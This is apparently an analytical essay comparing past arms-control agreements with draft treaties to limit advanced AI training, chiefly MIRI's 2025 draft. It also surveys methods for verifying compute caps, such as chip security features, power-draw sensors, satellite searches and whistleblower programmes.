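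After India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, the Conference on Disarmament agreed in August to set up a committee to negotiate a ban on producing fissile material for weapons. The committee met for a few weeks, and governments could not agree to renew it the following year. The United States proposed a draft treaty in 2006 that had no verification provisions. The Conference's consensus rule lets a single member block negotiations, and by 2010 Pakistan was doing so because it feared that India had more fissile material, much the same reason the Soviet Union had given.

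Several nuclear powers had meanwhile stopped producing weapons material without a treaty. The United States stopped producing plutonium in 1988, mainly for environmental reasons, and in 1992 President Bush announced that it would make no more fissile material for weapons. Burr reports that Britain, France, Russia and China announced or began their own halts during the 1990s. These governments already had large stockpiles. As with the withdrawals of 1991, they no longer wanted what they were giving up, so they could act by announcement even though they had failed to agree on a treaty.

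### Necessary, sufficient or helpful

Preparation is not necessary for quick action, since Bush and Gorbachev acted quickly without a prepared text. The biological weapons protocol is the clearest evidence that preparation is not sufficient either, because it stalled even though its text was recent and the crisis involved the weapons it covered.

Better evidence comes from comparing texts that were available during the same crisis. Before the Cuban missile crisis, both a limited and a comprehensive test ban had been proposed. Before Chernobyl, there were guidelines on notification and a much larger set of safety standards. In September 2001, the UN had a convention on terrorist financing and a draft convention on nuclear terrorism. Governments agreed quickly on one text in each pair and slowly on the other, so availability can't explain the difference.

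The level of disagreement explains these outcomes better than whether a text was ready. The disputes over inspections in the Soviet Union, compulsory reactor standards and the legal position of nuclear-armed forces were about power and sovereignty, and better drafting could not have settled them. Where agreement came quickly, such disputes either did not arise or negotiators kept them out of the text, as they did with underground tests, nuclear weapons accidents and the definition of terrorism. This pattern supports the view that the 1963 test ban was concluded quickly because its scope was narrow. Syria is the main exception.

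Preparation seems to help most when governments are already willing to agree and the agreement is complicated. Lawyers could have drafted the Partial Test Ban Treaty in a week or two, and the Security Council could probably have written its own definition of terrorist financing in a few more days. But the Chemical Weapons Convention took about twelve years to negotiate, and no one could have written its definitions and inspection rules, or hired and trained the inspectors, during the three days of talks on Syria in Geneva. Without the convention, the threat of strikes might still have produced a Syrian promise to disarm, but inspectors probably would not have been due to start on 1 October.

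The quick multilateral cases also had a standing body that could adopt the result: the IAEA's General Conference, the Security Council or the OPCW's Executive Council. A ready text is much less useful if nobody has the authority to adopt it. The number of states that had to agree mattered as well. One government could hold up the test ban or the fissile material cutoff at the Conference on Disarmament, while the Chernobyl notification convention needed only three willing states to take effect.

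### The cases that are hard to find

The four quick cases and five slow ones are well-known cases picked for comparison, so their proportions do not show how often a crisis leads to quick action. Successes are also much easier to find than failures, because treaties have signing ceremonies, anniversaries and official histories, while an unused draft is usually just filed in an archive.

Working backwards from successes also makes preparation look almost universal. Diplomats rarely propose anything wholly new, so a historian who searches for an earlier version of an agreement will nearly always find one. Even the withdrawals of 1991 had earlier versions. Kingdon's theory, in which policies are developed before the problems they are used to solve, can lead historians to the same kind of search.

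A fair test would list every serious shock over some period, note whether a text already existed, and count how often governments reached an agreement. The hardest cases to find would be those with no text and no agreement. The gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands of people in December 1984, may be one. No general convention on warning of chemical accidents existed then, and in 1987 the UN Environment Programme was still only proposing such conventions, modelled on the Chernobyl ones, according to Watanabe. But the Bhopal gas did not cross a border, so foreign governments had less reason to demand a treaty. The list would also include nuclear near-misses that led to no agreement, such as the Soviet false alarm of September 1983.

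These gaps make it impossible to estimate from nine cases how much preparation raises the chance of an agreement. The claims that preparation is necessary or sufficient still fail, because one good counterexample is enough to refute either.

Even a complete list of these crises would not show by itself that prepared texts speed up agreement, because people tend to draft texts on subjects where agreement already looks possible. The IAEA's members wrote guidelines on notification in 1984 partly because most of them could accept the idea, and that willingness would have shortened the 1986 talks even without the guidelines.

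## Draft treaties for limiting advanced AI

The most complete draft treaty for limiting advanced AI is the fifteen-article text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025 by Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit group in Berkeley. Unlike the IAEA's guidelines on nuclear accidents, it comes from people who say openly that governments are not yet willing to sign. The MIRI team published it so that leaders would have something to negotiate from once they became alarmed. The treaty concerns superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. The team fear that people would lose control of such a system and that human extinction could follow.

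### From a compute cap to a full draft

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil wrote an earlier text, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence, in 2023. Its central rule was a compute threshold, a limit on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Developers can estimate this number before training, when nobody can reliably predict what the model will be able to do, and more computation has generally produced more capable models. The treaty would have banned systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and required safeguards for those above 10²¹.

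Under Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty, governments would meet in Geneva every year to review the thresholds. They would also rehearse plans for stopping a dangerous training run and open a hotline between leaders for AI threats. The treaty would take effect 60 days after a second country ratified it. But Miotti and Wasil left the rules for inspections and the enforcing agency to later negotiations, so most of the difficult drafting remained.

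MIRI's draft treaty changed considerably before November 2025. That August, Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, described sixteen articles and a new agency modelled on the IAEA. Another early version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two of MIRI's leaders. That version gave power to a council of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states, which would decide most matters by majority. The November draft replaced these fifteen states with two, the United States and China. Those two countries lead AI development, and the MIRI team wanted changes to need approval from as few governments as possible.

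### What the 2025 draft requires

Article I forbids any party to develop superintelligence or to let anyone under its jurisdiction do so. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so the article adds a presumption that anyone who breaks the training limits in Article IV without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

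| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developer submits code and data, uses only approved methods, and needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training (further training of an existing model) above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

A permanent staff called the Coalition Technical Body would run the system. It could exempt uses it considers safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology, even above 10²⁴.

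Article V applies to any cluster with more computing power than 16 NVIDIA H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would have 120 days after the agreement took effect to find every such cluster, register it and place it in a declared facility. They would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Owners would keep their chips and could continue running existing models. Article VI would track new chips from the factory onwards and normally deny them to countries outside the agreement. Article VII would put the declared facilities under continuous on-site verification.

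The chip limit and the training limits mostly fit together. Sixteen H100s, used efficiently, would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a small unregistered cluster is a poor way to attempt a banned training run. The fit is weaker for post-training, because sixteen unregistered chips running at the same rate could break that ban by reaching 10²³ operations in 73 days.

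Limiting computation alone would not stop progress, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Article VIII therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips and on training spread across many sites. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research, though work on specific applications such as drug discovery would still be allowed. Under Article IX, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organizations. The MIRI team estimated that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, perhaps few enough to monitor, but Scher called checking the research ban one of the plan's weak points.

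The team accept that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that a race to superintelligence would be more dangerous to freedom, since it might leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology.

If a government suspects a hidden site, Article X lets it request a challenge inspection. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of approval, up to 20 times a year. Article XII applies when a party has credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the agreement, is trying to build superintelligence. If sanctions and similar measures failed, the party could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize chips or launch military strikes on AI hardware, and the other parties promise in advance not to treat this as aggression. Article XV lets a country withdraw on twelve months' notice. During that time it must hand over or disable its large chip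 clusters and chip-making equipment, and Article XII still applies to it after it leaves.

The executive council, made up of the United States and China, approves challenge inspections, rules on violations and amends the agreement, all by consensus. Either government could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, and apparently also a finding that it had cheated. In the fifteen-seat version, a majority could have approved such an inspection.

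The draft partly makes up for this by having the two governments check on each other with their own intelligence services and requiring the technical body to give them everything it learns. A party can also take protective action before the council reviews it. So if the United States and China suspected each other, they would have to rely mainly on their own instruments and threats. The parties to the Partial Test Ban Treaty were in much the same position, although they had far less to check.

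### Models in older treaties

The commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives precedents for nearly every article, most of them from nuclear and chemical arms control.

| Article | Main models |
|---|---|
| I. Purpose | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) |
| II. Definitions | A US Senate bill, for "artificial intelligence"; arms control treaties, for national technical means |
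| III. Council and technical body | The IAEA's Board of Governors |
| IV. Training limits | The 150-kiloton cap in the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty; the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty |
| V. Chip registration | The 1991 START treaty; the Chemical Weapons Convention |
| VI. Chip production | Factory monitoring under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles; nuclear export controls |
| VII. Chip use | IAEA cameras and seals; missile test data shared under START |
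| VIII. Research limits | The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 |
| IX. Checking research | IAEA interviews; a centre that gave Soviet weapons scientists civilian work |
| X. Information and inspections | The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty; the Chemical Weapons Convention |
| XI. Disputes | The Chemical Weapons Convention |
| XII. Protective actions | Chapter VII of the UN Charter; sanctions and attacks on Iran and Iraq |
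| XIII. Reviews of new models | Missile test data shared under START; the IAEA's public reports |
| XIV. Revision | The NPT's review conferences |
| XV. Withdrawal | The Chemical Weapons Convention; the Outer Space Treaty |

Articles X and XV borrow most closely from earlier treaties. The promise not to interfere with other parties' national technical means comes almost word for word from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The withdrawal clause copies the Chemical Weapons Convention, which uses the now-standard "extraordinary events" formula that Gromyko and Harriman settled in Moscow.

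Other precedents fit less closely. Those for Article VIII are mostly American laws on nuclear secrets, exports and patents. For Article XII, the commentary cites the UN Charter, which gives the Security Council the power to use force, as well as attacks that individual states carried out on their own. In neither case did governments agree beforehand to accept each other's strikes. The MIRI team also cautions that a precedent shows only that governments can adopt a measure, and the measure might still fail for AI.

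### The draft on the day after a shock

If American and Chinese negotiators took up the draft the day after an AI accident that frightened both governments, they could sort its articles roughly as follows.

| State of the text | Articles |
|---|---|
| Usable more or less as written | XI (disputes), XIII (model reviews), XIV (revision) |
| Needs new numbers | II (definitions), IV (training limits), V (chip registration) |
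| Needs a political decision | I (purpose), III (council), VI (chip production), VII (chip use), VIII and IX (research), X (inspections), XII (protective actions), XV (withdrawal) |

The three usable articles are procedural, and lawyers know similar ones from earlier treaties. Negotiators could also keep the paragraphs on national technical means in Article X and the withdrawal formula in Article XV. But most of these clauses depend on the council and the technical body, so the two governments would have to agree on Article III first.

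Articles II, IV and V have a workable structure. Negotiators could keep it and replace the thresholds and deadlines, which the MIRI team call their best guesses. But numbers can also be political. The draft's limit of 20 challenge inspections a year happens to match the number the United States proposed in 1960 during the failed negotiations over a comprehensive test ban, so Article X belongs in the last group.

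The nine articles in that group would require the two presidents to decide whether to ban superintelligence, whether to let each other's inspectors enter data centres and question scientists, and whether to authorize attacks on third countries. An American president would also have to give up the country's lead in AI, a drawback the MIRI team acknowledges. Taiwan complicates matters because it makes most of the world's AI chips and Beijing claims it as Chinese territory. The commentary suggests copying the arrangement under which the IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities through an agreement that includes the United States.

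The draft is incomplete. Seven bracketed notes leave details to annexes still to be written, such as what counts as an AI chip and how to monitor chip factories. The draft also has no article on signature, ratification or entry into force, although Article V counts its 120 days from entry into force. A treaty lawyer could supply the wording quickly, but the conditions chosen for entry into force can decide whether a treaty ever operates, as the comprehensive test ban shows.

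Such gaps are unsurprising, since the team wrote on the book's website, "We are not policymakers and we are not well-versed in international law." They present the text as an illustration and expect governments and experts to draft the real one, probably as several separate agreements. Leaving the wording for later is reasonable, because experienced lawyers in Moscow rewrote the test ban's central article in a morning. But experts would need a long time to write the annexes, so preparing them in advance would save the most time, and the draft offers little on them.

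### How compute thresholds age

A fixed training limit allows more capable AI every year. The MIRI team rely on an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. On that trend, negotiators using the draft later would have to lower its cap of 10²⁴ operations to hold AI to the level the cap was meant to allow in November 2025. The last column shows how long sixteen unregistered H100s would take to reach the lowered cap.

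| Draft opened | Equivalent cap (FLOP) | Time for 16 H100s to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| November 2026 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months |
| November 2027 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 12 weeks |
| November 2028 | 3.7 × 10²² | 4 weeks |
| November 2029 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days |

By late 2029 the cap would have fallen almost to the level where monitoring now begins, and the 16-chip limit would no longer prevent anyone from secretly exceeding the cap. Progress could also be faster than average. In the same research, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, accounts for a 7.2-fold saving by itself.

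The 2023 treaty has already aged in this way. Its cap was also 10²⁴ operations, though Miotti and Wasil counted 32-bit ones and MIRI's draft uses 16-bit ones as its standard. If the threefold trend held, a training run of that size in late 2026 would match one of about 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations in late 2023. According to MIRI's *Summary* of its draft, GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

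Researchers also disagree about where to set the cap. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, and the strict caps among them range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. At threefold a year, that thousandfold range equals more than six years of progress. One of the eight, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), describes the policies behind a "Compute Pause Button" that would halt training above a critical threshold, but it is a policy framework without treaty text.

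Another objection to MIRI's cap is that many existing models exceed it. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and about 30 with more than 10²⁵. The MIRI team reply that they set the cap low on purpose, because nobody knows where the danger begins and because algorithms will keep improving until an agreement takes effect. They point out that the Washington Naval Treaty made navies scrap dozens of large warships, whereas their draft would let people keep using existing models.

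If the thresholds became outdated, the technical body could propose new ones, and its director-general could impose an urgent change for thirty days before the council had to approve it. The team also expect the research ban to make the thresholds go out of date more slowly. These remedies would begin only once the agreement took effect, so if the draft had waited a long time, negotiators would have to recalculate the thresholds under pressure.

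Delay could undermine the draft's focus on training as well as its numbers. The MIRI team chose that focus because, in August 2025, they did not think running existing models could do much to advance the creation of superintelligence. Each new generation of models makes that assumption less safe. Once it fails, governments would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them, which the team say would require more invasive measures. By contrast, the central prohibition in the limited test ban draft contained no numbers and was as usable in July 1963 as it had been in August 1962.

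### Ending the limits

Negotiators would also need to decide when the limits should end, and older treaties offer little guidance. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed eight of them, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement. None states conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose, and their exit terms mainly cover how a dissatisfied member can leave. MIRI's team suggests possible conditions for lifting its proposed ban, such as a years-long record of success in making AI systems safe, but the fifteen articles of its draft treaty contain no test for when to lift it.

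Finke recommends a five-year agreement with the training limit in place from the start. During those years, a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. The idea comes from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members committed to research before accepting specific cuts. Finke warns that companies expecting a fixed end date could spend the time preparing to race again.

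Finke proposes that members give four months' notice before withdrawing, while MIRI proposes twelve. The fastest construction of a large data centre so far took about four months, so a member could leave in time to stay ahead of an outside country that had started building one. MIRI wants a year so that inspectors can remove the departing country's chips. Governments would probably find Finke's version easier to sign, but it would give the remaining members much less protection.

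### Standing with governments

The August 1962 draft was much shorter than MIRI's, but it had a far better diplomatic position.

| | Limited test ban draft, August 1962 | MIRI draft, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Written by | The American and British governments | Four researchers |
| Presented in | The official negotiating forum in Geneva | A research report, later conference proceedings |
| Reply from the other side | Refusal, because it allowed underground tests | No sign of one |
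| Length | Six articles on four pages | Fifteen articles in a report of over fifty pages |
| Scope | Three kinds of test that each side could largely detect from outside | Training, chips, research and enforcement worldwide |

When the Soviets refused the 1962 draft, they showed which part they found unacceptable, and the US government had already approved the text. Nobody knows which clauses of MIRI's draft China would reject, and American negotiators would need approval at home for every clause before offering it.

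Chinese official texts are more general. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* includes an October 2023 foreign ministry statement supporting UN discussions on an international institution to govern AI. In July 2025 the government issued an action plan and proposed a global AI cooperation organization (Zhang and Chen, 2025, *China issues action plan for global AI governance*). CADE's *Chinese science organisations release global AI governance initiative* summarizes principles for international governance published by sixteen Chinese science organizations. Chinese scholars have also drafted a domestic law, available in English as CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*. These texts are not treaty drafts, and as groundwork they resemble the brief references to better communications in the superpowers' 1962 disarmament plans, which at least made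 the idea of a hotline familiar.

Some Western legislators want national bans on superintelligence (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill to ban it permanently (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). In Britain more than 70 members of Parliament asked Andy Burnham to back a similar bill by Alex Sobel, but the government answered that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Such a bill would bind only one country, but it could show a foreign government that a treaty had support, as the Senate resolution of May 1963 did for the limited test ban.

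Governments have gone further on autonomous weapons. Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons to begin* (2026) describes a New York forum, cosponsored by six governments, where ministers and UN officials called for negotiations on a binding agreement to begin that November. However, a weapons treaty would not restrict the training of general-purpose models.

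When *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026, its abstract still stated that the political will to adopt the MIRI team's draft did not exist. MIRI argues that policies often lack support until shortly before governments adopt them, and that a crisis, a near miss or public pressure could change leaders' minds. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. Khrushchev's change of position in 1963 shows that political will can appear quickly, but he accepted the narrower of the two drafts on offer.

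### The staged path

MIRI's team do not expect governments to adopt the full agreement all at once, and they sketch a hypothetical path to it in six stages. In the first, the United States and China promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking their own chips and research. In the second, they open secure channels between senior AI and cybersecurity officials and tell each other about major training runs in advance. In the third, they negotiate training limits and test ways of verifying them. The full agreement is the fourth stage. The last two stages cover the work needed to make superintelligence safe and, eventually, to develop it.

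The first two stages look much more like the agreements governments reached quickly after past crises. A secure channel resembles the hotline, and advance notice of training runs partly resembles the Chernobyl convention on warning of accidents. Neither would require a country to stop training models or admit inspectors.

But the MIRI report gives these early steps only a few lines each, while the fourth stage has fifteen articles. The 2023 treaty likewise has only one sentence on its hotline between leaders. If a crisis led governments to want a communication channel or a warning system, negotiators would find the idea in both drafts but would have to write nearly all the terms themselves, as Stelle and Tsarapkin did in 1963.

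## Verification studies for an AI agreement

A government that accepted a limit on AI training would want to know whether its rivals were keeping to it. It would have to find out where their AI chips were, what the chips were running and what their researchers were working on. Each side could verify the Partial Test Ban Treaty with its own instruments. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, cite the Cuban missile crisis as evidence that a severe threat can push rivals into quick cooperation. They add that even then, governments might cooperate only if they could check on each other.

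A working paper from the American research institute RAND divides verification into four checks. A developer first declares which large clusters of chips it owns and how it has used them. The verifier must then establish that the declared work happened as described, that it obeyed the rules, that the declared clusters did nothing else, and that no undeclared clusters exist. A cheater would exploit the weakest check, so three good checks offer little protection if the fourth is poor.

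Baker and colleagues consider only work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. MIRI's draft treaty would monitor any cluster above 16 H100s, which would be much harder. Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle perform all four checks by itself. One uses features built into the chips, two use devices attached to them, and three rely on people.

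### Features built into chips

Security features built into the chip offer more exact information than any other layer of verification. A chip with secure boot starts only with approved system software. That software could log the code, data and model in use and sign the log with a secret key stored in the chip, so a verifier would notice any alteration. A related feature, Confidential Computing, could let the verifier run an agreed test on a model and get the result without seeing the model.

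However, the verifier would have to trust a chip that a rival owns and may have made. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of such technology, and engineers often can't fix a hardware flaw after manufacture. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. Koopmanschap and Barten put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million. Replacing them all at the same price per chip would cost about $600 billion.

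Limited versions of these features already exist. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, used some of them to run confidential safety evaluations in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Those partners were cooperating, but a treaty verifier would have to assume that a well-equipped government was trying to cheat. Baker and colleagues think that current chips would probably fail against such a government.

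### Devices attached to chips

Network taps would copy a random sample of the data passing between chips. Both governments would examine the design beforehand, since each would fear hidden spying equipment. A verifier could compare the traffic with the declared work and notice a large undeclared job. But makers package some of the fastest connections with the chips, so tapping those would mean redesigning the hardware. Encrypted traffic would also be useless to the verifier without the key.

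In 2025, engineers still had to design a suitable tap or find one already on sale. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) has since proposed a way to record a cluster's traffic without relying on a processor that both sides trust. The method provides raw evidence of how a known cluster is used, but it does not help find hidden clusters.

The other kind of device is an analog sensor, which measures something physical, such as the power a chip draws. A verifier could use these readings to estimate how much computing a cluster did and see whether the declared work accounts for it. The verifier would check the declarations themselves by rerunning random pieces of the work on a small cluster that both sides guard. Sensors are simpler than taps and work with existing chips, but they are imprecise, and a small violation could fall within the margin of error.

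An operator could also disguise training as inference, the everyday use of a finished model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example in which training uses 40 per cent of a chip's capacity and inference uses 20 per cent. Slowing the training to match inference would double the time it takes, and a determined government might accept the delay.

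Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested whether a current sensor could detect disguised AI training. Kimpson clamped a probe to the power supply of a single NVIDIA H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The detector was trained only on permitted work, which was inference and idling, and flagged anything different. Kimpson then disguised training in five ways, for instance by alternating it with inference. The detector flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained training. Running continuously, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, half of them within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

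Earlier detectors learned from labelled examples of training and did worse against unfamiliar disguises. Kimpson reports that detection fell to 43 per cent for one disguise in a study by Rahman and Tajdari. In a study by Gargiulo and Kulp, detection fell as low as 48 per cent, but a second test restored it to at least 98 per cent.

Kimpson's approach depends on a clean initial recording of permitted work. If inspectors leave out a permitted activity, the monitor's alarm sounds almost constantly whenever the chip does it, so they soon notice the mistake. If the operator secretly runs training during the recording, the monitor can miss later training with no sign of a fault. Adding 18 windows of training to 340 windows of permitted work was enough to make it miss one kind of hidden training. Inspectors would therefore need close control over the recording session, even though the monitoring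 afterwards is unobtrusive.

The experiment also used one chip, a small model and an operator who did not adapt to the detector. At one false alarm per 8.8 hours, separate monitors on 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,000 false alarms an hour, though that rate is uncertain because it is based on a single alarm. Inspectors could perhaps look only for alarms on many chips at once, because a large training run needs many chips working together. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a related detector that looks for the regular rhythm of training steps in power readings. Over a long run, it catches most disguised training within a day. It is designed for chips that train in step with each other, so less synchronized training might escape it.

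### Methods that rely on people

Whistleblower programmes would use what employees already know. Staff could see some of their employer's declarations, meet verifiers regularly and report violations in confidence, perhaps for a reward. Interviews could expose people who did not intend to confess, if their accounts conflicted. Without the other government's consent, intelligence agencies could recruit sources, intercept communications or break into computers. Any of these methods could reveal a hidden data centre or a falsified training record.

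They are also the most ready. American regulators have paid more than $2 billion to financial whistleblowers since 2010, and inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention may interview a facility's staff. But a government could give the secret work to a small, loyal group and watch its members closely. Nobody knows how likely such a group would be to leak.

Large AI projects have been hard to keep secret because they involve so many people. Meta listed 529 contributors to its Llama 3 models, and Google listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. As AI does more of the research, a secret project needs fewer people, so the verification layer that governments could use soonest is likely to weaken.

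Baker and colleagues do not include inspections in the six layers. They treat searches for undeclared clusters as a supplement because inspectors first need to know where to look, and a government could put a data centre underground or under water. Inspectors could do much more at declared sites.

### Physical access in place of technology

Scher and Thiergart, both at MIRI when they wrote, argue that inspectors with enough access could do much of the verification that technology cannot yet do. Chips might one day report their own location securely. Until then, inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. They could read the code running on a cluster instead of relying on signed logs. In an emergency, they could confirm that the operator had cut off the power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial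 Superintelligence* follows this approach, starting with inspectors who have continuing physical access to chips and developing on-chip methods later.

One of Scher and Thiergart's proposals requires less access. Large training runs need fast connections among thousands of chips, while inference can work within much smaller groups. Inspectors could limit the data entering and leaving each group of, for example, 128 chips, and use cameras to check that nobody rewired it. The inspectors would not have to see any code. Scher and Thiergart thought operators could set this up with existing networking equipment in under a year. The limits might prevent some permitted uses, such as generating video. They would also stop working if researchers learned to train large models over slow connections, and research on this was already advancing in 2024.

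Giving inspectors access is politically difficult. Scher and Thiergart compare the secrecy a government might want for its AI code and models to the secrecy around nuclear weapon locations. They suggest that inspectors could live on site with limited contact with home, since the secrets they saw might be obsolete within months or a couple of years. Permanent inspectors in a country's best data centres would be a far larger concession than the two or three visits a year that Khrushchev offered after the missile crisis. Syria accepted immediate inspection of any site in 2013, but under the threat of air strikes.

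So access can replace missing technology only if a shock makes leaders willing to allow it. Better technology would reduce how much access they would have to concede.

### Checking research

MIRI's draft restricts research as well as training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check or support such a restriction, from search warrants to automated reviews of a company's code. Scher finds secret data centres the hardest problem. About half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed fewer than eight H100s to develop, and MIRI's draft would let anyone keep 16 unregistered.

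Small experiments would not be enough for a secret project, because many ideas that work on a few chips fail in large models. The project would therefore be tempted to try its results on a big, registered cluster, where reviewers could look for methods that were unknown before the agreement. Scher considers this kind of review one of the most valuable options, along with automated code review at declared companies. It would not stop a project that had enough secret chips for the larger runs too.

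Governments could begin with whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence, but many methods of monitoring chips need substantial research first. Scher also expects AI systems to be doing much or all AI research by the time an agreement takes effect. AI systems are easier to copy and hide than scientists, although people would object less to constant surveillance of software than of researchers. He is still unsure how well governments could verify a research ban.

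### What one government could check alone

Satellites can search for data centres without the host country's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, the power needed for roughly 10,000 H100s, because such sites have distinctive cooling equipment. That figure comes from a single test, in which a computer program recognized every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed every one below. Nobody had deliberately hidden the buildings. A site with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container and has no distinctive visible features.

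How useful this is depends on the rule. A site with 10,000 H100s is about the smallest that satellites reliably find. The table shows how long such a site would take to reach various training caps if each chip performed 10¹⁵ operations a second, close to its maximum.

| Training cap (FLOP) | Time for 10,000 H100s to reach it |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 28 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 12 days |
| 10²⁶ | 4 months |
| 10²⁷ | 3 years |

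Satellites alone would therefore be almost useless for MIRI's cap of 10²⁴. Two of the eight proposals compared by Koopmanschap and Barten use a cap of 10²⁷. Satellites would help more with that cap, because a site too small for them to detect would need years to exceed it. But an operator could link several small sites together, and satellite images can't show what a data centre is running.

Tracing chips through sales records narrows the search somewhat. Public sources link 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. They cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, and a million chips would still be enough for many secret projects.

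A freeze on building large data centres is probably the most useful rule that a government could check today without help. Satellites can monitor construction, and a violation would be visible for months. The freeze would have to cover ordinary data centres as well, because they look much the same as AI ones from above, and it would not affect chips already installed. It would be a cruder measure than a training cap, but a test ban that left out underground tests was also cruder than a complete ban.

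### Test detection in 1958 and 1962

The United States had been detecting Soviet atmospheric tests since 1949, but underground tests were harder to detect. The experts who met in Geneva in 1958 relied heavily on data from one contained explosion in Nevada the year before. By 1962 the data were better, but not enough to settle the dispute over inspections.

| | Atmospheric tests | Underground tests | AI training, late 2026 |
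|---|---|---|---|
| Detection from outside | Reliable for most tests | Possible for larger tests, but easy to confuse with earthquakes | Large data centres are visible, but their work is not |
| Joint review by governments | Agreed findings in 1958 | Agreed findings in 1958, disputed within months | No published equivalent known by August 2026 |
| Data | Many real explosions | One main explosion in 1958, more by 1962 | Mostly controlled experiments, some on a single chip |
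| Equipment in place | National monitoring systems | National seismometers; no agreed international network | Satellites, but no treaty sensors in data centres |

The entry on joint review rests mainly on Tom Milton's *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* (2026). Milton runs Amodo, a Sheffield company that builds verification tools, and he acknowledges his commercial interest. In August 2026 he urged the UK AI Security Institute to review pilot projects such as Amodo's own, which tests ways of verifying inference. He thought a resulting paper would be the first public one on such schemes with a government partner. American and Chinese specialists may have compared methods privately, but diplomats would need findings that both governments would accept.

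Experts outside government have not filled that gap either. Miles Brundage co-wrote both the RAND study and *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), another large study from the same month. Aaron Scher co-wrote the second study and MIRI's draft treaty. The field is small and its members know each other's work, so their agreement carries less weight than agreement between rival governments would.

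*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) comes with a realistic public dataset of 930 ordinary recordings and 680 in which the operator tried to deceive the detector. The recordings cover 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. But each lasts only five seconds, and both these recordings and Kimpson's come from H200 chips supplied by Amodo. Neither set can show how a detector would perform in a large commercial data centre whose owner had months to study the detector.

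Chip monitoring in 2026 therefore looks more like underground test detection in 1958 than atmospheric test detection in 1963. Experiments have shown that signals exist, but the results come from few settings and might not hold in others. Chip monitoring may even be in a worse position than underground test detection was, because a chip's owner can rewrite its software to change the signals a sensor picks up, whereas a nuclear explosion in the air can't avoid releasing debris.

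The 1958 findings on underground tests also show the danger of agreeing too soon on too little evidence, since new American data undermined them within months. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union measured each other's underground explosions in a Joint Verification Experiment, which Milton calls key to the adoption of nuclear verification. He would like governments to run similar experiments on AI in 2027.

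### Studies before a shock, equipment afterwards

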